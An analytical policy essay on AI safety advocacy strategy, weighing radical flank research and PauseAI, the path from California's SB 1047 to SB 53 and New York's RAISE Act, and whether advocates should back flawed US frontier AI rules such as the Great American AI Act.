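The bills before Congress in late 2026 would let companies keep building frontier models under supervision. PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants governments to stop that work until someone can show it is safe. Supporters of the bills disagree about whether PauseAI makes the bills easier or harder to pass. Researchers call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank, and they call the influence of those groups on support for moderate ones the radical flank effect.

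Radical demands can either help or hurt moderate ones. After meeting someone who wants to halt frontier AI, a legislator may find a request for safety reports modest by comparison. Or she may conclude that everyone who worries about AI wants a halt and that the reports are a first step towards it, in which case the moderates lose by association. Bills can affect one another in the same two ways. A strict bill that fails may make a later one look mild, or it may lead legislators to distrust anything its sponsor writes.

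### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s while studying the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that militant Black activists had provoked a white backlash that hurt moderate groups. Haines reasoned that if this were true, outside donors would have given the moderates less. He collected figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970 and ranked them from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

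The income of moderate civil rights groups generally rose from 1957, while donations to the two most radical groups fell after 1965, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's 1988 book. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven white donors towards the moderates. He also noted that the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met long-standing demands of the moderate groups, at a time when many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual methods.

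Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. Haines had no income figures for the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, which are important to his argument. Even without any radicals, donors might have given more to moderate groups because they had seen police attack peaceful marchers on television. Donors are also an unusual audience, because a foundation that wanted to calm things down had a reason to fund moderates, whereas a voter could lose patience with the whole movement.

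### Radical tactics and radical agendas

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect with two online experiments. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The experiments varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately.

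The first experiment, with 1,116 Americans, was about animal rights. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all eating of animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year, and it either marched or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

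When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

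A radical agenda did not reliably raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. This counts against the hope that PauseAI makes other groups look reasonable. PauseAI makes a radical demand but forbids its members to break the law, so its closest match in the experiments is the group with a radical agenda and peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was higher when people read about that group than when they read about one that was moderate in both respects, by 0.22 points out of seven in one experiment and 1.75 out of 100 in the other. With roughly 280 and 410 people reading each version, chance could easily have produced both differences.

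Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts a group's tactics more than its agenda as a sign of what the group is like, because the tactics are things it has actually done. They also acknowledge that reading about the two groups in quick succession made participants more likely to contrast them. Opponents of a movement often try to convince people that its groups are really the same, but nobody did this in the experiments.

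Ostarek and co-authors (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a working week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had a polling company survey 1,415 people just before the blockade and again just after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more.

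The 2.6-point rise could have other causes, because a United Nations climate conference was in the news at the same time. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil is better evidence, but people who followed the news closely that fortnight may have heard more about both groups. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies; the association was slightly negative, though that could be chance. Friends of the Earth may have gained supporters without making any law easier to pass.

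The largest experiment found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a survey of 8,001 French adults, some of whom saw a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and a moderate climate group did not become more popular.

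Smaller experiments by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues in *The Radical Flank* also gave mixed results. A radical wing increased support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but in an American dispute over fracking it only reduced support for the radicals. Contrast with radicals therefore seems to help moderates in some settings, but the effect is small and advocates cannot count on it.

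### What extreme protest does to its own cause

Two of the researchers who found that radical tactics can help moderates had already shown that such tactics can hurt the movements that use them. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on causes of the left and the right, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in all, according to Psyciencia. People gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the cause itself. They tended to see the actions as immoral and to feel they had little in common with the protesters.

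Extreme protests create a dilemma because they also attract attention. Kovacheff told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they get more news coverage, which makes more people aware of the movement.

Other experiments suggest that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. In a survey experiment by Joly, people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists, but the obstruction did not significantly change support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies with much the same result, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 British adults.

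Most of these experiments used short descriptions written by researchers. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests in Britain. The 2,573 people who had just read an article were more likely to consider the environment an important issue than the 649 who had read none, and most of the other effects were positive too. Real articles usually explain why people are protesting, which may soften the reaction.

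Attention can help moderates even when it makes the radicals unpopular. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, but they made insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. AI safety advocates have less to gain from such attention than they did a few years ago, because most of Quinnipiac's respondents were already worried about AI by autumn 2026. A reputation for extremism would harm advocates as much as ever.

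### From SB 1047 to two milder laws

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with three sponsoring groups: the Center for AI Safety, which was mainly concerned with catastrophes; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic came to favour it after it was amended.

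The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill.

In their final report in June 2025, the experts took no position on particular bills but favoured public disclosure of companies' safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and assessment by outsiders. Wiener included much of this in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

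New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
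| Developers with the main duties | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
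| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The two later laws mainly require them to state what precautions they take and to follow them. The fines are also lower. For a model whose computation cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million.

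### Did the defeated bill help the later ones?

California seems to show a contrast effect, in which a radical demand makes a later, moderate one look reasonable. After Newsom vetoed the first bill, the same senator sent him another with the same compute threshold but fewer duties, and he signed it. After a year of argument about shutdowns and lawsuits, a duty to publish a safety plan may have seemed modest. This is roughly the door-in-the-face technique, in which a large request is refused before a smaller one is made. The veto also led to the experts' report, which gave Newsom a respectable reason to accept a narrower bill.

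After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 threatened the industry with a much less friendly bill, which might come from a broader alliance with unions and other critics of technology companies. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, urged them not to do this. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency requirements, and expected that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. SB 53 contains whistleblower protection and transparency requirements. Ball's proposal fits the theory of contrast, which predicts that opponents who fear a worse bill will offer better terms, but he may have preferred those measures all along.

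SB 53 also cost companies far less, which could explain its success even without the contrast with SB 1047. Most leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks by then, as they had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If Wiener had started with a disclosure law, he might have passed it in 2024, in which case SB 1047 delayed such a law in California by a year.

A strict bill can make a moderate one look reasonable, but the comparison can also make the strict bill look excessive. In New York, it worked against the stricter bill because Hochul had a milder California law to copy and companies could ask why they should face different duties in each state. Legislators kept the shorter reporting deadline and a higher fine for repeated violations but lost the ban on unsafe releases.

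Leicht thinks SB 1047 gave the opposition practice. The bill united technology companies, Andreessen Horowitz, and members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, against it. Some of the same investors and executives later funded the AI super PACs. But this opposition did not stop SB 53 from passing in California, where it should have been strongest. Its main effort moved to Washington, where it sought federal preemption of state AI laws. SB 1047 probably contributed to the push for preemption, although the hundreds of other state bills introduced in 2025 would have given companies a reason to want a single federal rule anyway.

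Both readings can be true, since the bill may have prepared California's lawmakers to accept a moderate law while persuading investors to fight all such laws in Congress. There is little sign that the defeat discredited Wiener or his cause in California. The fight even improved the advocates' standing with some people on the left, who had suspected them of exaggerating the danger to promote the industry. That suspicion was harder to hold when the advocates were fighting three of the largest AI companies, and the socialist magazine *Jacobin* covered their side fairly.

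### The case for a radical wing

In 2023 Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, argued for public campaigning, saying that AI safety advocates had relied almost entirely on working inside companies and governments. She argued that demanding a global pause would make licensing or compulsory testing seem less controversial. She also expected it to shift the burden of proof from critics to companies, which would have to show that their models were safe.

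Elmore drew on the example of the animal welfare movement. Some activists break into farms to film the conditions, others campaign against food companies, and others work with those companies on alternatives to meat. A company that fears the first two groups has a reason to talk to the third. Similarly, Elmore expected AI companies under public pressure to be more willing to let outside evaluators test their models.

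She also thought that the public found a pause easier to understand than joining an AI company to protect people from AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording, and another organisation's version of the poll found 51% support. If half the public already agrees with PauseAI, its demand is radical mainly to legislators and companies, so any contrast with moderate demands would have to influence them.

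Elmore accepted that campaigning could make AI a partisan issue. She wrote that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents would reject it overnight. She expected AI to become political whatever advocates did, and recommended a broad coalition as a partial defence.

One of Elmore's arguments shows how association can hurt moderates. She cited NEPA's environmental reviews as an example of how paperwork alone can slow large projects. For people who expect dangerous AI within five years, she wrote, a few years' delay would be "a godsend". Tabarrok considers the same delays the law's great failure. A company that opposes a modest reporting requirement could quote Elmore as proof that the requirement's supporters want delay for its own sake, even if the bill's sponsors don't.

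### Why shared funding matters

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly separate. He doubts that people will see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors may end up paying for both the protesters and the policy experts. Few outsiders know the field well enough to tell its organisations apart, and its opponents already trace who funds whom.

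The experiments by Simpson and colleagues give a rough idea of how much separation moderates need. In the one about animal rights, radical tactics gained the moderate group 0.24 points and cost the radical group 0.95. Suppose that everyone who sees the two groups as separate gives the moderates the gain, and everyone who sees them as one gives them the whole loss. The moderates break even when the share who see them as one is:

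0.24 / (0.24 + 0.95) ≈ 20%

On these assumptions, the radicals do more harm than good once more than a fifth of the audience sees the groups as one. A radical agenda is worse for the moderates, because the group that held it lost 1.93 points and the moderates made no reliable gain to offset any loss. Nobody has measured how many legislators or voters see AI safety groups as one, but the online campaign of September 2026 tried to increase that number.

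Donors could also damage the public support that advocates already have. Leicht argues that senators rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws partly because the anger about it looked genuine. If well-funded safety groups had spent the previous year organising that anger, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, but he thinks its role was negligible compared with that of the populist right.

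Leicht has a further objection that does not depend on money. A mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while useful AI rules keep changing with the technology. A movement founded in 2023 to stop models at the level of GPT-4, or above 10^25 training operations, would now be making a demand that nobody could meet. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths. An AI safety movement would have no such figure, so its members could not use one to judge whether a change of demand was progress or betrayal. Leicht would prefer separate organisations for particular groups, such as young people, workers or artists, each with its own narrow issue.

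His objection to shared funding is the more convincing of the two, but it does not rule out a radical group that raises its own money and stays away from the policy organisations. The objection about simple demands is weaker against PauseAI, because a call to stop until it is safe contains no number that can go out of date.

### Which fears bring people out

Elmore and Leicht both assume that a movement for AI safety could become large. The Social Change Lab's British trial of March 2026 suggests that fear of extinction would not make it grow large. The trial scored messages on an index of how willing they made people to act. Harm to the environment scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

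The index only compares one message with another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were ready to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial tested messages about harms, not moderate and radical demands, so it does not provide direct evidence about contrast or association. Still, its result is consistent with the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigners can mobilise more people by talking about harms close to those people's lives.

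The protests of early 2026 fit this too. On 28 February, PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug and other groups that campaign on existing harms, according to PauseAI (2026). Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands, while another count was about 300. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the developers gave up the project.

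Advocates who want more supporters therefore have a reason to campaign on data centres, jobs and children. Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever has organised voters will shape the result. But a wider coalition is also more likely to win a badly designed rule. People who join because of their electricity bills will ask for limits on data centres, which would be poorly targeted as a protection against catastrophe because developers could train the same models somewhere else.

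However, advocates may be able to warn about both existential risk and more immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence and harassment.

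Transformer reports that people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media cheered. Those comments do not show what most people thought, because users shocked by a crime have less reason to post a joke about it. The article does not measure any change in opinion. The experiments on extreme protest suggest that violence would reduce support for any group the public held responsible. However, they tested actions organised by a group, and this looks like the act of one man whom the group disowned.

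Support for AI regulation evidently survived the attack. About six months later, most respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted independent safety standards, and members of both parties had proposed strong federal powers over frontier models. A small drop in support could have gone unnoticed, and the attack may have affected AI executives, who now had reason to fear for their families, more than it affected voters.

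Moderate groups had already begun to distance themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its work with the public, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down. The centre's quick response is the kind of separation that Simpson and colleagues expect to strengthen the contrast between moderates and radicals, but a leading moderate group had still hired him.

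## Whether safety advocates should support a flawed rule

Moderate groups have to decide what to do when legislators offer them a flawed rule. They can support it, campaign against it, wait until the danger is clearer, or focus on government testing bodies instead. The choice depends mostly on how much of the danger will arrive before a better rule could take effect, and on how much the flawed rule lowers the chance of getting one.

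### Accepting the offer

The case for accepting a flawed rule depends on expecting no better one soon. In June 2025, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) predicted that the federal government would not act on AI safety for years. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Salib also thought that if one state passed a sensible law, others might copy it instead of writing incompatible ones.

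The states did copy each other. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have substantially identical transparency provisions, and that a federal draft of June 2026 took some of its wording almost directly from California's SB 53. Salib was too pessimistic about the federal government. Within a year the White House had arranged voluntary tests of frontier models and members of both parties were drafting bills, though Congress has still not passed one. The state laws did not prevent more ambitious proposals, and they gave the drafters a text to start from.

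Even people who want a worldwide ban on superhuman AI have reasons to welcome weak rules. Officials could not enforce a ban without knowing who can train the most capable models, and a reporting duty would give them that information. Published safety tests and whistleblower protections make it more likely that outsiders will hear about an alarming result. A group also risks very little by publicly supporting a weak bill when no stronger bill is competing with it.

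A company can satisfy a weak law with little effort. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only superficially, and California has no realistic way to demand more. After passing such a law, legislators may also feel that they have dealt with the subject. A statement of support takes little time, but a group that spends a year lobbying for a weak law could have spent it lobbying for a strong one.

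### Waiting for clearer evidence

Leicht suggested in 2024 that advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible and harder for opponents to dismiss. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he also gives the best reason not to rely on waiting. He notes that natural disasters strengthen environmental causes and that Three Mile Island turned people against nuclear power, but AI "could go well up until it goes really badly." The first serious accident might be so large that it leaves no opportunity to legislate.

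In 2026 clearer evidence of danger arrived without a catastrophe. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to support a federal bill. This favours waiting, since a demonstration of what a model could do was enough to change a legislator's priorities. However, the demonstration also led to the order against Fable 5, which officials improvised because they had no suitable law. Evidence of danger is most useful to advocates if someone has already drafted a good rule.

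Waiting also requires a source of evidence. If nobody has to report incidents or publish test results, the public may learn of a danger only when a company chooses to announce it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. An advocate who wants to wait therefore has a reason to support even weak disclosure rules in the meantime.

### Building institutions first

Leicht thinks advocates should have spent more of the two years after ChatGPT's release on founding, funding and protecting AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models and advise officials. Companies have little reason to fight these institutes because they cannot punish companies. Their staff can build expertise and a reputation, so their recommendations carry more weight than a campaigner's when the danger becomes concrete.

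Bullock also argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, which he thinks possible within two years, only the federal government will have the money, expertise and legal authority to regulate it properly. He adds that an agency cannot hire and train people for this work in a few months, so it has to start before anyone knows exactly which rules they will enforce.

A testing body without legal powers can examine only the models that companies agree to show it. An administration that dislikes its advice can ignore the advice or close the body down.

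### Opposing misdirected rules

Some rules may be worse than none. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives several fictional examples. In one, an agency created to prevent catastrophe refuses computing power to a small laboratory that wants to study how models work, but approves requests from defence contractors who know how to fill in its forms. In another, the United States shuts down its AI companies in a panic, researchers move to countries that care less about safety, and the danger returns within one to four years. In a third, a licence requirement makes useful downloadable models illegal, leaving everyone dependent on the few companies pushing hardest for more powerful AI.

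The essay presents these examples as illustrations of what heavy regulation could do, so they don't show how often it happens. They also have little bearing on a law that requires companies to publish a safety plan, because such a law doesn't ration computing power or ban any model. But they are a good reason to ask how officials would use a new power, whatever its sponsors intend.

Leicht warns safety groups against "politically poisoned" wins, such as broad state AI bills or alliances with opponents of data centres. If one clause of a long state law drives three start-ups out of business, opponents can blame the safety movement, whether or not its members cared about that clause. He suggests that advocates might even publicly distance themselves from such bills.

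Leicht listed another campaign like the one for SB 1047 among the fights to avoid. But a federal draft that he liked later used wording from SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047. He could answer that SB 53 succeeded because it was much milder. Still, an advocate who had stayed out of California would have missed one of the movement's more useful victories.

### A rule for deciding

A simple formula can show what these disagreements depend on. Divide the total risk of an AI catastrophe into the part that falls before a better rule could apply and the part that falls afterwards. Let h be the early part's share of the total. The flawed rule removes a share r1 of the early risk. A good rule would remove a larger share, r2, of the later risk, but adopting the flawed rule lowers the chance of getting the good one by d. Supporting the flawed rule pays if:

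h × r1 > (1 − h) × d × r2

The left side is the risk that the flawed rule removes, and the right side is the protection that it is expected to cost later. The two are equal when:

break-even d = (h × r1) / ((1 − h) × r2)

Suppose, for illustration, that the flawed rule removes 5% of the early risk and a good rule would remove 40% of the later risk. If 30% of the risk comes early, the break-even d, the drop in the chance of a good rule at which the flawed rule's harm equals its benefit, is 0.015 / 0.28, or about 5 percentage points. A flawed rule that cut the chance of a good one from 50% to 40% would then do more harm than good. If 70% of the risk comes early, the break-even d is 0.035 / 0.12, or about 29 points, and the same rule would be well worth having.

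Salib and Leicht could therefore agree about how much damage a clumsy rule does and still disagree about supporting it, because Salib stresses how fast AI is advancing and Leicht assumes there will be later opportunities. An advocate who cannot choose between 30% and 70% can use the average, 50%, as long as the other numbers are the same in both cases, which gives a break-even of 12.5 points.

The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats the flawed rule as useless after the early period, but if no good rule arrives, the flawed one may still be in force. Suppose it goes on removing 5% of the risk until a good rule replaces it, and that the chance of a good rule would have been 50% without it. The break-even points rise:

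| Share of risk that comes early | Break-even d if the flawed rule helps only early on | Break-even d if it stays until a good rule replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 9 points |
| 30% | 5 points | 13 points |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 21 points |
| 70% | 29 points | 40 points |

The formula also leaves out the rule's burden on those who pose no danger, such as a hospital waiting for a licence, and the effort that advocates could spend on something else. The flawed rule could also make a good one more likely, which would make d negative, although the formula assumes the opposite. Colorado's first AI law, for example, may have made its narrower replacement possible by giving companies a reason to negotiate.

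Most importantly, it treats supporting a rule as equivalent to adopting it. A group that endorses a bill usually changes its chances only slightly, but may lose credibility whether or not the bill passes. In the case where 30% of the risk comes early, if the rule itself would lower the chance of a good one by 2 points, adopting it would remove about 0.9% of the total risk. If the group's endorsement makes adoption 5 points more likely, the endorsement would remove one twentieth of that on average. A loss of reputation that cut the chance of a good rule by a fifth of a point would cancel out that benefit.

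This helps reconcile Leicht's advice with Salib's. A legislator with a decisive vote should often accept a flawed rule that a small campaign group would be wise not to endorse. The group has more reason to endorse the rule if its support could decide the result or if the rule's faults are unlikely to embarrass the group.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

So far r1 has been positive, meaning the flawed rule does at least a little good. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how it could be negative. They model a generalist company that develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that then adapts it for a use such as health care and sells the result. Each pays for its own work on performance and safety, and the two companies share the revenue. The government sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, and the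 generalist knows that minimum before it starts.

A simplified version with invented numbers, which leaves out performance, makes the mechanism easier to follow. Each point of safety in the final product earns each company $1 million, because customers pay more for safer products. Adding x points costs a company:

cost = x² / 10 million dollars

Without regulation, each company adds 5 points of safety, because a sixth would cost more than it earns. The product then has 10 points, and each company makes a profit of $10 million − $2.5 million = $7.5 million.

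Now suppose that the government requires the specialist's product to have at least 9 points. The generalist can do no safety work and leave the specialist to supply all 9 points. The specialist spends $8.1 million on this but still makes a profit of $0.9 million, so it stays in business. The generalist's profit rises to $9 million, while the minimum standard has cut the product's safety from 10 points to 9.

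A minimum of 7 points would change nothing, because the generalist would earn only $7 million by leaving all the work to the specialist. A minimum of 12 would raise safety to 12. In the full model too, a rule can backfire only if its minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without it, and a rule that covers only the generalist never backfires.

Rules that apply to both companies can benefit everyone. If the generalist has to reach 7 points and the final product 14, each company adds 7 and makes $9.1 million, more than it would without regulation. Neither would add that much alone, since the other would get half of the revenue from its extra work. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device, because each company can invest more once it knows the other has to do its share.

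They prove that some weak rules backfire in a wide class of such models, but their proof assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and penalise every violation, that the companies know each other's costs, and that the companies would invest something in safety without regulation. It also assumes that the specialist's work never makes the AI model less safe, although the researchers acknowledge that adapting a model can do so in practice.

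That last condition limits what the model implies about catastrophes. Customers pay for a medical product that makes fewer mistakes, but they may pay nothing extra for an AI model that is less likely to help a terrorist. If a company does no work on such a danger, a weak rule cannot make it do less. But frontier companies do some of this work, partly to protect their reputations, so a weak rule could still reduce it.

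Under this model, the case against a law is strongest when it regulates only the businesses that use AI. The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act fall mostly on the providers of particular applications, but the Act also regulates general-purpose models, which should reduce the problem. SB 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models. On this evidence, an advocate who has to choose between a weak rule for hospitals and a weak rule for frontier developers has a reason to prefer the one for developers.

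### The Great American AI Act

Safety groups had to apply these arguments to an actual proposal in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft covered subjects from school lessons to cybersecurity, but its main safety provisions applied to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call. They would also have had to report serious incidents and let independent auditors examine their precautions. In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

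House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors argued that a framework needed bipartisan support to survive changes of government.

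The federal provisions had advantages over the state laws. Under the Illinois law, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules against this. The federal draft would have let an agency license auditors, revoke their licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which might have forced xAI to publish a better one.

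Bullock concludes that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written. His main objection is the preemption clause. He thinks most safety groups would support the exchange or stay neutral if the clause removed only the three frontier laws that the draft would replace. But the clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. He expects them to read it to cover more than those three laws. Trahan's own office said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI content.

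A flawed federal rule that preempts state laws does less good than it seems to. Suppose the federal provisions would remove 5% of the early risk, but the state laws they replace were already removing 3%. The net r1 is then 2%, and with 30% of the risk coming early, the break-even d falls from about 5 points to about 2. Preemption could also raise d, since states could not test stricter laws that Congress might later copy. The three-year limit would reduce that damage.

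Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies rejected the draft, expecting a better offer. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later, and Americans for Responsible Innovation considered it an improvement. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the new bill's uniform national standards were still meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The groups' opposition may have helped improve the offer, but legislators publish discussion drafts to revise them, so some changes would probably have come anyway.

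The November elections may also have helped those who held out. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. Any law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Leicht points out that it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

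A short wait can make sense. If 10% of the total risk falls in the year without the draft's protections, and the other numbers stay as in the first example, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good law by more than 1.4 percentage points. The danger is that the wait lasts five years instead of one. On 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer were still pressing House leaders to act immediately, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

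Bullock said he would support the bill if it had narrower preemption, stronger federal powers and better protection for whistleblowers. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix the whistleblower provisions and the unclear enforcement of audits. Conditional support like Bullock's gives an advocate most of the benefits of bargaining and risks less credibility than a full endorsement. But it is harder to combine with an advertising campaign against the bill's sponsor, like the one against Trahan.

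### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

The US AI Safety Institute is a test case for Leicht's advice to build institutions first. The Biden administration set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. At the end of 2024, Leicht warned that the institute was in danger because of its link to Biden's executive order. In his later essay, he noted that few Democrats were trying to protect it.

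The institute continued after the order ended, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work moved further towards national security, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026 its researchers tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Britain's AI Safety Institute also survived a change of government, and in 2025 it too dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Security Institute.

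In the United States, voluntary testing continued while the compulsory reports in Biden's order ended, which is consistent with Leicht's argument. This is only one comparison, and other explanations are possible. Companies may have wanted to keep a federal body they already knew, and a new administration could use the staff's skills against Chinese competitors. Britain's institute faced an easier transition, since the Labour government that inherited it was not hostile to its purpose.

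CAISI has survived, but its influence has been less impressive. When the danger became more concrete in 2026, Trump let the National Security Agency, rather than CAISI, decide which models needed special attention. CAISI's staff could test a model such as Fable 5, but they could not give officials a lawful and predictable way to stop its release.

The Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a permanent legal basis, $100 million a year and the power to write rules and license auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the provision that would have made CAISI permanent came from an older bill with support from both parties. This is some evidence that building an institution first makes later rules easier to write, since the sponsors could give new powers to an agency that already existed.

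A statute would not have made CAISI independent, however, because the commerce secretary would have appointed its director. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Congress can make an agency harder to abolish, but it cannot easily make an unwilling administration use the agency's powers well. Bullock still thinks the powers would be worth creating, because a later event might change the administration's mind, and it could then act without waiting for Congress.

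The new powers could also have reduced some of the goodwill that helped CAISI survive. Leicht observes that the AI Office receives the complaints about the EU AI Act because it has to enforce the Act. Companies that now voluntarily show CAISI their unreleased models might be more guarded if it could penalise them. Congress could reduce this problem by giving testing and the power to penalise companies to separate bodies, but the draft would have given both to CAISI.
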